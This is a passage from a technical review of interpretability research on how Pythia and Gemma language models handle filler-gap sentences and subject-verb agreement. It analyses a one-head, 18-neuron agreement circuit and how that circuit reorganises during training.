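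The apparent role of an intermediate word could in principle be an artefact of DAS. The linear probe isn't trained on the output, yet it mostly identified the same words as important in each layer, which makes the overall finding more credible. The claim of distinct stages is less certain because it is based on only a few checkpoints, and a gradual change between two of them would look abrupt.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used ordinary patching to track filler-gap sentences in the same model during training. The effects rose steadily, and faster in the early layers than in the later ones. Embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked") had nearly reached their final pattern by step 4,000. Pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is"), which were about 15 times rarer in a sample of English, were still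 below theirs at step 10,000. The two studies can both be right, since one measures at which words a patch works and the other measures how strongly it works.

### Transfer between filler-gap constructions

Linguists group many different sentences under the heading of filler-gap dependencies. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven of them:

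| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
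| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

They trained a DAS direction on one construction, or on all but one, and then used it to patch the others. If each construction had its own mechanism, a direction from embedded questions should do nothing in a cleft. The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, with similar ones for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. (*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a follow-up on how models learn these sentences, mentions only the 6.9B model.)

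In single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on other filler-gap constructions than on two control tasks at every word position. One control was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. The other contrasted intransitive and transitive verbs ("ran" and "liked"), which also makes the model choose between a full stop and "him".

The second control is meant to exclude directions that only promote a full stop. It can do this only at the verb. Before the verb, the differences between its two prompts don't affect what comes next, so a patch there has no useful information to copy and is almost certain to score low. The low transfer to agreement is better evidence about grammar, but it could also be low because "is" and "are" are not the words the direction was trained to promote.

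Directions learned on common constructions tended to transfer to others, while rarer constructions such as pseudo-clefts mostly benefited from directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model sees rare constructions too seldom to learn separate mechanisms for them. Relative clauses and topicalisation are exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions, but their directions transferred poorly, perhaps because they resemble the rarer constructions less. Topicalisation is rare but benefited little from directions learned on other constructions.

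Transfer was also weaker between sentences about people ("who") and sentences about things ("what"), even within one construction. In sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions from single-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", lost most of their effect around "said", and partly regained it by the final verb. The early success is expected, because the words up to "nurse" don't show that a second clause is coming.

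Weak transfer from "who" to "what", or across clauses, could mean that the direction overfitted its training sentences rather than that the model uses separate mechanisms. Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS directions on Pythia-1B and found that they generalised poorly to sentences with an entirely different vocabulary and a second template.

### Shared heads for gaps but not for polarity items

Ordinary patching avoids these problems because it involves no training. Kumon and Yanaka patched whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B on the same seven kinds of filler-gap sentence, with more varied words. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 were important at the last word in all seven kinds. The early MLP blocks process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. A control task about capital cities had a clearly different pattern. The results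 held for the new vocabulary and for a small set of natural sentences, and the constructions again shared heads in larger Pythia and Gemma models.

This is the best available answer to the worry that DAS created the shared structure, since a method without training gives a similar result. The two results aren't identical, however, because constructions can share a head that carries different information in each. Only the DAS transfer provides evidence here that the information is also similar.

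Polarity items gave a different result, with the important components varying by context. Kumon and Yanaka tested "any" and "ever" in eight contexts, including negation ("No student"), conditionals ("if the guest eats any"), questions and superlatives. They measured how much a patch changes the probability of the polarity item itself, because the alternative ("some") is often acceptable in both prompts. After "No", some of the relevant attention occurred in earlier layers than in the other contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the components vary because the contexts that permit "any" have different meanings and don't form one grammatical pattern.

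To check the three filler-gap heads, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Larger factors generally helped with filler-gap sentences, including kinds that weren't used to find the heads. They also helped with polarity items and with *binding*, the rules that govern reflexives. For subject-verb agreement, all of the improvement came from sentences with a distracting noun in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. The heads may therefore have a more general role in connecting words across a sentence's structure, as Kumon and Yanaka propose.

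The amplified values are artificial, so this shows only that the heads can help with agreement, not that the model normally uses them for it. Amplifying other heads in the same layers would be a useful comparison.

The heads could serve both purposes even though filler-gap directions transfer poorly to agreement. A head's output has many dimensions, so it could encode the presence of a filler along one direction and the subject's number along another. Yao and colleagues describe a one-dimensional channel of this kind for number in a single head of Pythia-1B.

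## Eighteen neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B

In the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons (MLP activations). Patching these moves the model 83% of the way to the other verb form. Most of the effect comes from the head, and the evidence for the head is good. It is much less clear whether so few neurons are enough to give the head its signal, or whether this is the only circuit that would work.

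### Building the circuit

The search used 400 minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", built from 16 subject nouns and six prepositions. The second noun was singular in half the pairs and plural in the rest. The score G is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, for is/are, was/were and has/have.

Yao and colleagues first tested every attention head at the last word, and head 7 of layer 13 (L13 H7) scored far higher than the others. They then ranked the neurons with RelP and added a few by hand that an earlier DAS analysis had suggested, because their outputs pointed along the direction that encodes number in the next layer. This gave 21 candidates. In each of three pruning rounds, they removed each neuron in turn, scored the circuit again, and dropped the neuron whose absence mattered least, which left 18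 neurons.

They don't claim that this is the smallest or best circuit, and stopping at 18 neurons was a matter of judgement. The hand-picking probably mattered little, since all 18 rank in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients.

### From the subject to the verb

Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight are at the last word, in layers 14 and 15. The table gives the average activations of six of them.

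| Neuron | Position | Singular subject | Plural subject | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, 3793 | Subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | Detects plural nouns |
| Layer 12, 1535 | Subject | −0.08 | 2.87 | Detects plural nouns |
| Layer 14, 1160 | Last word | −0.06 | 2.88 | Promotes plural verbs |
| Layer 14, 4146 | Last word | 1.67 | −0.05 | Promotes singular verbs |
| Layer 15, 2511 | Last word | −0.05 | 1.36 | Opposes plural verbs |
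| Layer 15, 2305 | Last word | 1.46 | −0.10 | Opposes singular verbs |

All ten subject neurons are active on plural nouns and off (slightly negative) on singular ones, as expected if the singular is the default. Attention head L13 H7 then carries the subject's number to the last word. Because Pythia's heads and MLP blocks run in parallel, only the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15 can receive this head's output, which explains why the other eight neurons are in those layers.

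Three of those eight promote the right verb form, one after plural subjects and two after singular ones. The model therefore has neurons specific to the singular at the last word, although it has none at the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found much the same arrangement in Pythia-70M.

The other five neurons work against agreement. Ablating any one of them raises G by 2.7 to 7.0%, and ablating all five raises it by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34. Yao and colleagues kept them so that the circuit would represent what the model does, not just score well. The reason the model has them is unknown. They might limit how strongly the model favors the right form, since a G of 3.48 already makes that form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

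### What 78% and 83% mean

On 192 new pairs, mean-ablating the circuit lowers G from 3.48 to 0.76, so the right form is only about twice as probable as the wrong one:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78

Patching the circuit with its values from the other prompt takes G to −2.29, which makes the other form about ten times as probable. Changing the subject itself would take it to −3.48:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83

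Yao and colleagues repeated both tests on what they call the *scope*: the same head, every neuron at the subject in layers 1 to 12, and every neuron at the last word in layers 14 and 15. The scope has 114,688 neurons (14 layers of 8,192), more than 6,000 times as many as the circuit. Its necessity is 83% and its sufficiency is 88%, each only five points higher than the circuit's.

This comparison overstates the 18 neurons' contribution, because both sets include L13 H7, which alone reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency. The 18 neurons add 11 points of necessity and 15 of sufficiency, while all 114,688 neurons add 16 and 20. The 18 neurons therefore provide roughly 70 to 75% of what the full set adds to the head, so the effect is still strikingly concentrated.

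However, the scores provide little information about the ten neurons at the subject. Once we overwrite the head's output, the neurons that feed the head can influence the verb only by another route, such as another head. The sufficiency would be about 83% whether L13 H7 normally gets its signal from ten neurons or ten thousand. Pruning couldn't reveal the difference either, because it relied on the same scores.

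In a separate, more direct test, Yao and colleagues intervened only on neurons at the subject and needed about 31 to reach 50% on both measures. Ten neurons are therefore unlikely to supply most of the signal by themselves.

### Other sentences and words

The circuit came from sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it also works on most others that Yao and colleagues tried.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
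|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText (80 examples) | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |
| With an added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

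The relative clauses are easier than the ones Marks and colleagues used. The second noun is always singular, so it is an attractor only when the subject is plural. The verb in the clause is in the past tense, so its form doesn't repeat the second noun's number.

The WikiText examples come from real articles, but Yao and colleagues changed past-tense verbs to the present and wrote the singular or plural counterpart of each sentence. All 80 begin with "The" followed by the subject, as the templates do.

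Some of their other tests vary the subject's position, which the templates in earlier studies rarely did. Sufficiency is 85% for "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where another noun comes first, and 88% when two adjectives lengthen the phrase after the subject. So the circuit doesn't depend on the subject being the second word or a fixed distance from the verb. How L13 H7 distinguishes the subject from the other nouns is still unexplained, and patching between minimal pairs is poorly suited to finding out.

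New words make little difference to sufficiency, which is 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verbs, such as "runs" and "run". The verb result helps answer Solinsky and Pakhomov's objection to relying on verbs like "is" and "are".

Short-distance agreement appears to use the same mechanism as agreement in the longer sentences, plus a shortcut. Patching the circuit with values from the longer sentences moves simple sentences 85 to 93% of the way to the other verb. Patching in the opposite direction moves the longer sentences only 53 to 59% of the way. One plausible reason is that the subject is the last word in a simple sentence, so neurons there can affect the word scores directly and less of the signal has to go through the head.

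Patching the circuit clearly fails when "often" is added at the end. The model's preference before patching is slightly stronger than it was without the adverb (3.70), but patching lowers it only to 0.56, so the model still favours the original verb. Most of the number information must be taking another route. Yao and colleagues suggest that the late neurons may be specific to predictions right after a noun phrase. "Noun phrase" here can only mean the whole subject phrase, since "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb and still reaches 80%. The test patches the head and the late neurons together, so it doesn't show which of them stops mattering after an adverb.

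### One dimension of the head

L13 H7 produces 256 values, which a final matrix converts to the width of the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction in this 256-dimensional space that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Part of L13 H7 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 67% | 68% |
| One direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

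The direction does about three points better than the whole head. With DAS this can be a warning sign, but here the gap is small and the remaining dimensions account for it. Adding their −3.3 to the direction's 71.5 gives 68.2, almost exactly the sufficiency of the whole head.

A single direction works across all the nouns and prepositions, while the other 255 dimensions together do not favor the correct verb. This is more informative than the existence of a suitable direction, which is unsurprising because a distinction with two values needs only one dimension.

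### What the circuit leaves out

The MLP block of layer 0 is outside both the circuit and the scope. Mean-ablating it at the subject cuts the probability of the correct verb to about 44% of its original value, while ablating the block in layer 5 changes almost nothing. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may construct the number signal and that their circuit only transports it. That would fit Pythia-70M, where the first MLP block already has plural-noun features. But the test measures the probability of the correct verb among all words, not relative to the other form, so ablating the block might lower it by removing information about which noun the subject is.

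Other heads also carry grammatical number. L15 H2 has a necessity and sufficiency of at least 14%. It is in the last layer, so it writes directly to the word scores and bypasses the late neurons. L7 H6 is next, at 6%. If Kumon and Yanaka number the heads in the same way, L7 H6 is one of the three they found in filler-gap sentences, and it would also have a small part in ordinary agreement.

Some of the number information reaches L13 H7 indirectly, through the preposition. When Yao and colleagues patched the connections into L13 H7 one at a time, the connection from the preposition had about half the effect of the connection from the subject (0.18 against 0.38). Earlier heads must therefore have copied the number from "guards" to "near", much as in the indirect route in Pythia-70M. The circuit contains neither those heads nor any neurons at the preposition. But patching L13 H7 also replaces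 whatever it read there, so the circuit's measured effect includes some contributions from components outside it.

Even a sufficiency of 100% wouldn't show that the rest of the model lacks information about the subject's number. Suppose 1,000 neurons at the subject each encode its number, and a single head adds up their signals. Patching that head would completely flip the verb's number, but all 1,000 neurons would still encode the original one. A sufficient circuit may therefore just be a place where many signals are combined. In Pythia-1B, the word embeddings of "guard" and "guards" differ, so the information also exists outside the 18 neurons.

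Yao and colleagues tested whether the other neurons in the scope affect the verb. They left the circuit alone and replaced the other neurons' values with values from random sentences. G was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences matched the original subject in number and 3.54 when they didn't. The difference is tiny, but the paper doesn't specify whether the head's output was free to change. If it was frozen, the test couldn't have detected neurons that act through the head, which are the ones in question.

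### Other circuits for the same behaviour

Several studies have found that quite different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits in toy networks that matched the network's behaviour without error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result in GPT-2, after finding one circuit of connections between heads and MLP blocks and then searching for another while penalising reuse of the first circuit's connections.

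For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this guard", "these guards"), the paper's two circuits got 100% and 96% of cases right. Of the connections in the two circuits combined, only 5.8% were in both. For the number of reflexive pronouns, the circuits got 98% and 91% right and shared 5.3% of their connections. The paper doesn't report a separate result for subject-verb agreement.

The results don't quite establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model has several mechanisms active at the same time. On the gift task, each of two circuits was 100% accurate alone, but removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%. If the circuits were independent mechanisms, either one should have kept the model accurate after the other was removed. Perhaps the 96 connections they share are essential, or the remaining circuit works only when most of the model is switched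 off. The search also rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail the task. Like DAS, it can assemble a circuit that works without showing that the model uses it.

Searches without such a penalty find circuits that are more similar to each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched Pythia-1B for subject-verb agreement circuits using sentences with an attractor. The circuits contained about 151 of the model's 10,009 connections. Circuits from repeated searches with equally common nouns shared 78% of their combined connections on average, compared with 59% in Pythia-1.4B.

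They attribute the differences partly to greedy pruning. Each removal changes the circuit that the next decision depends on, so a small difference in the data can determine which of several workable routes remains. Yao and colleagues also pruned greedily, but only for three steps.

The closest neuron-level evidence comes from a different task, answering two-step questions such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of a film. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in three small models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Patching the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer (the main character) in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model's original preference was weak.

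The same exhaustive test is feasible for the 18 neurons. They have 262,144 subsets, and Yao and colleagues report that one evaluation takes one or two seconds, so each measure would take three to six days on one GPU. The eight late neurons alone have 256 subsets, which would take minutes. The test would show how many of the chosen neurons are dispensable, but not whether other neurons could replace them.

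*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that neuron circuits differ considerably between individual examples of the same task. The average sufficiency of 83% over 192 pairs may therefore hide some sentences for which these neurons matter much less.

### A similar route in Gemma

The exact neurons may not be unique, but the general mechanism also appears in another family of models. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in 2024 that Gemma 2B also has a head that writes the subject's number along a single direction and feeds a few late neurons. Both heads are labelled L13 H7, but this is a coincidence, since the two models have different architectures and were trained separately. In Gemma 2B, neuron 2069 of layer 13 dominates its block's contribution. It promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when its value is negative. Pythia's neurons can't go far below zero, which may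 be why Pythia-1B uses separate neurons for the two forms.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular verbs. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only for plural subjects. The resemblance to Pythia-1B is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent because both took their English templates from CausalGym.

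*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. The important heads were more alike among languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and ones whose verbs don't. English fell in between, and came closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. The prompts ask for the conjugation of a named verb and put a pronoun directly before it, so they test how a model chooses the verb form but not how it finds a distant subject.

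## How the agreement circuit changes during Pythia's training

The circuit of one head and 18 neurons comes from the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B. The model had already learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but it then relied on two other heads and on hundreds of neurons at the subject. In repeated training runs of Pythia-410M, the number of neurons usually fell too, while the heads changed in a less orderly way. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this reorganisation, but nobody has tested them.

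### Circuits at 154 checkpoints

Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used these checkpoints to search for circuits for four tasks, including agreement, throughout the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For agreement, they had 200 prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and scored a model as Hanna did, by how much more probability it gave to verbs that agree with the subject than to verbs that don't. At each checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection between heads and MLP blocks, and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's score.

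Except for Pythia-70M, the models ended up with similar scores and learned each task after a similar amount of text. Pythia-70M also got noticeably worse at agreement towards the end of training.

Tigges and colleagues mainly conclude that a model's algorithm stays the same while its components change, but they tested this only on the task of working out who receives a gift. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head that copied names suddenly stopped after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads compensated. The heads that copy the right name or suppress the wrong one still accounted for over 70% of the direct effect of all heads. There is no comparable test for agreement, so the paper doesn't show that the algorithm for agreement is stable.

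For agreement, they report only which components belong to the circuit and how many there are. During training, each model's circuit gradually became more like its final version, though components kept joining and leaving. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (correlation 0.72). Some of the changes in components may come from the circuit search rather than from training, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got somewhat different circuits when they repeated a search on the same fully trained model.

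Tigges and colleagues also say that agreement depends mostly on MLP blocks and involves little attention, but they don't show results for this. This claim would make sense if their prompts put the verb right after the subject, but their example has "on the cabinet" between the two. They may simply mean that the circuit has few heads, like Hanna's circuit for Pythia-160M.

### The first 2,000 steps

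Yao and colleagues tracked agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The runs, called *seeds*, differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training text. Through step 512, every model got less than 2% of the minimal pairs right because it favoured the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the ten seeds had a median accuracy of 96.9%, with a range from 88.5% to 100%.

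Scoring by pairs hides a stage that may come in between. Both prompts of a pair have the same attractor ("The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets"), so a model that matches the verb to the last noun gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. To see such a stage, one has to look at each kind of prompt separately:

| Prompt | Always "is" | Match the last noun | Match the subject |
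|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | Right | Right | Right |
| The key to the cabinets | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The keys to the cabinet | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The keys to the cabinets | Wrong | Right | Right |

The first two rules each get half of the prompts right, so a model could switch from one to the other without changing its average accuracy.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked agreement in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds of each size. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except those followed by a singular attractor, and fell on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. After that, accuracy improved on all kinds of prompt. Yao and colleagues still saw only singular verbs at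 step 512, which doesn't quite match this timing, but the two studies used different sentences.

Michaelov and Arnett's results for other verbs suggest that the early preference for "is" comes from word frequency rather than a general preference for singular verbs. In the training text, "is" occurs about 2.1 billion times and "are" 0.8 billion times, but "know" occurs 131 million times and "knows" 11 million. With verbs like "know", the models at first preferred the plural form.

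Michaelov and Arnett suggest that a model first learns how common each word is, then which words follow which, and then longer sequences. Their best evidence is the timing for verbs like "admires", which the models split into two tokens, while the plural "admire" is a single token. To predict the second half of "admires" from the noun, a model has to look back two tokens instead of one, and the last noun began to affect predictions later in training for these verbs. They didn't compare the models' predictions with actual counts of word sequences, so they leave open whether the models were relying on those frequencies.

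The two studies also differ on what happens later in training. Michaelov and Arnett report that accuracy kept improving until the end, but in Yao and colleagues' tests, median accuracy for Pythia-410M fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7%. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, as failed pairs rose from two to ten out of 192. All of these late errors involved an attractor of the opposite number. Over the same period, the model's average preference for the right verb form grew slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48, even though it made more attraction errors. Yao and colleagues call this "somewhat mysterious".

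### When the number becomes readable

A probe can show whether a model's activations contain the number (singular or plural) of the coming verb before the model uses it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained such probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and combined them with a new measure, *Concept Energy*, which is meant to show when training puts pressure on a concept.

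The measure starts from the direction in the residual stream that the probe uses to tell singular from plural. The researchers then compute the gradient of the model's ordinary next-word loss, which shows how a small change in the residual stream would affect the loss, and find what share of its squared length lies along the probe's direction. They do the same for a control probe trained on random labels. With a single direction for each probe,

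Concept Energy = log₂(share along the number direction / share along the control direction)

As an invented example, if the number direction captures 0.8% of the gradient and the control direction 0.2%, the Concept Energy is log₂ 4 = 2. A Concept Energy of zero would mean that the loss is equally sensitive to both directions.

For agreement, the probe's advantage over its control rose fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357. Wang and colleagues treat these as simultaneous because there are so few checkpoints. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sentences rose fastest around step 1,414, somewhere between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000, which fits the jump that Yao and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues interpret this delay in accuracy as a sign that the loss gradient changes before the behaviour does.

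But at step 300 the probe may have been detecting the number of the wrong noun. In every sentence it was trained on, at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, so a plural noun at the end of the prompt is a good clue that the verb will be singular. A baseline that uses only the last token is 84.7% accurate, and the probe beats it only after roughly 1,000 steps. Before then, the probe could have done well by detecting the last noun's number and predicting the opposite. If so, the early peak reflects information about nouns in general, and the subject's number became readable at about the same time as the model began to choose the right verb. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

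### Fewer neurons at the subject

Yao and colleagues tracked how many neurons agreement depends on. At each checkpoint, they used RelP to rank all the MLP activations at the subject. They then defined k₅₀ as the smallest *k* for which the top *k* neurons together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

They tested only neuron counts that are powers of two and estimated the values in between. Suppose the top 32 neurons reach 44% on the weaker of the two measures and the top 64 reach 56%. The 50% mark is halfway between these scores, so k₅₀ is estimated as 2^5.5, or about 45. Small differences in k₅₀ between checkpoints are therefore not very meaningful.

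| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of ten seeds | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the fall in k₅₀ happens by step 18,000, in the first eighth of training. After that, k₅₀ has no general trend. It keeps falling in some seeds (from 178 to 29 in seed 5) and rises again in others (from 24 to 58 in seed 9). Even at its highest, 555 neurons, k₅₀ is only 0.4% of Pythia-1B's MLP activations at one position.

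In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Twenty of them were still in the larger set at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final set. Training therefore seems to have narrowed down an existing group of neurons instead of building a new one.

Seeds 3 and 4 are the exceptions. Training loss spiked in both, and k₅₀ jumped at the same points, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 3 still handled agreement well after its spike, and k₅₀ came down again, but its final set includes none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000. This makes it a particularly good example of how little the behaviour depends on which neurons a model uses. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to choose the right verb and learned it again, but training ended before its set of neurons could shrink. It kept one neuron out of 35.

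A low k₅₀ could be misleading if RelP ranks neurons better at later checkpoints. To check this, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a different version of the gradient. They took the top 1,024 neurons from all positions and measured how much they added to the heads' effect. At step 2,000, the best 16 provided 12% of the added necessity and 18% of the added sufficiency. By the end of training, they provided 52% and 65%. The other gradient version gave similar figures. The change is large, but both versions rely on gradients, so the check isn't fully independent.

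It is less certain that the number signal itself was once spread over hundreds of neurons. The embeddings of "key" and "keys" already differ, and an attention head can read this difference directly. When researchers patch only neurons, the embedding still carries the original number, which counteracts the patch. If the neurons add little to the embedding's signal, researchers would therefore have to patch many of them to reach 50%. If a few neurons later amplify the signal strongly, patching those few is enough. The RelP scores fit this account. The score of the strongest neuron at the subject rose from 0.05 at step 2,000 to 0.40 at the end of training, while the overall preference for the right verb hardly changed. The fall in k₅₀ may therefore be due as much to individual neurons becoming stronger as to fewer neurons carrying the signal.

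### From the last layer to layer 13

The heads in Pythia-1B changed more slowly. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, in percent.

| Head | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15 H7 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| L15 H2 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| L13 H7 | 3.5 at most | 11.5 | 21.6 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 67.1 |

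At step 5,000, the agreement head was L15 H7, which has almost no role in the finished model. The change was gradual, and for thousands of steps L15 H7 and the head that replaced it both carried a good part of the signal.

Yao and colleagues also traced which heads carry each important neuron's effect. They patched a neuron at the subject, then patched it again while blocking its signal through one head. Whatever part of the effect disappeared must have gone through that head. The neurons worked mostly through L15 H7 early in training, then through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and finally through L13 H7. Yao and colleagues describe the neurons as following the heads, but the neurons at the subject need not have changed. They write to the residual stream, which any later head can read, so the shift could have happened just because L13 H7 learned to read the same signal.

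The MLP blocks contribute more after the move because those in layers 14 and 15 can receive the output of L13 H7 but not that of a head in the last layer. The strongest neuron at the last word had a RelP score of only 0.01 at step 2,000 and 0.69 by the end of training, which was higher than any neuron at the subject.

L13 H7 also came to rely more on the indirect route through the preposition. Between step 18,000 and the end of training, its connection from the preposition grew from 0.04 to 0.18 of the full effect of changing the subject, while its connection from the subject grew only from 0.32 to 0.38. When Pythia-1B learned polarity items and filler-gap sentences, it also added routes through intermediate words late.

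The ten seeds of Pythia-410M don't show the same pattern. In four of them, the leading head at step 2,000 was still the leading head at the end. In the other six, a different head took over, which was in an earlier layer in three seeds, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The final leading heads are all in layers 16 to 23 of 24, on average about as far through the model as L13 H7 is in Pythia-1B.

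No model kept the same three top heads from step 2,000 to the end. These changes can be minor, since the second and third heads can be quite weak. In the finished Pythia-1B, the third head scores only 6.4%, and a small change could put another head in its place.

The leading head's score fell in eight of the ten seeds, and the median fell from 69% to 54%. In most runs, agreement therefore came to depend on fewer neurons at the subject and less on any single head. Pythia-1B is unusual because one head took over two thirds of the transport of number, so its final circuit is a poor guide to how concentrated that transport is in other models.

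### Why the circuit might change

The patterns have some support, since the fall in the number of neurons appears in most seeds and doesn't depend much on the 50% threshold. With a 70% threshold, however, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the end of training, probably because the model relies more on neurons at the last word by then. Yao and colleagues say they have no explanation for what causes the patterns.

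They suggest that the first circuit forms more or less by chance from features that happen to be useful for agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. The overlap between the early and late neurons in Pythia-1B fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit if the model merely strengthened its best neurons and the rest played no part. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could go back to an early checkpoint, disable the neurons that later drop out, and continue training. If those neurons are a scaffold, the small circuit should form later than it normally does, or not at all.

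Yao and colleagues also see a parallel with *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after its training accuracy has stopped improving, the network replaces the memorised solution with a sparser, more general one, and its accuracy on new examples jumps. Pythia's agreement circuit likewise becomes sparser after accuracy has levelled off.

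The rest of the parallel is weak. At step 2,000, Pythia-410M already got about 97% of the test pairs right, probably not by memorising sentences like "The guard near the doctors". Its accuracy on these pairs then fell slightly instead of jumping. The early circuit could still be less general in other ways, such as working only across short phrases. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on relative clauses, new words and real sentences only at the final checkpoint. Running the same tests on a circuit from step 2,000 would show whether the later one is more general, and would need no new training.

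Seed 3 lost its small set of neurons in a loss spike and then arrived at another small set, which hints that training favours such solutions whatever the starting point. This is a single run, though, and seed 4 didn't form a new small set.

The gain in useful MLP blocks may help explain why the signal moved to an earlier layer in Pythia-1B, but it doesn't explain why the signal moved to a later layer in two of the seeds. Tigges and colleagues suggest that when one head loses a function, others compensate as they do when a researcher ablates a head. That could explain why performance stays level while the heads change, but not why the first head loses its function. Four seeds kept their leading head and six didn't, although all ten had the same architecture and training text, so chance differences in the starting weights or the order of the text must play a part. Restarting one model from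 step 2,000 with the text in several different orders would show how much of the later change is already settled by then.
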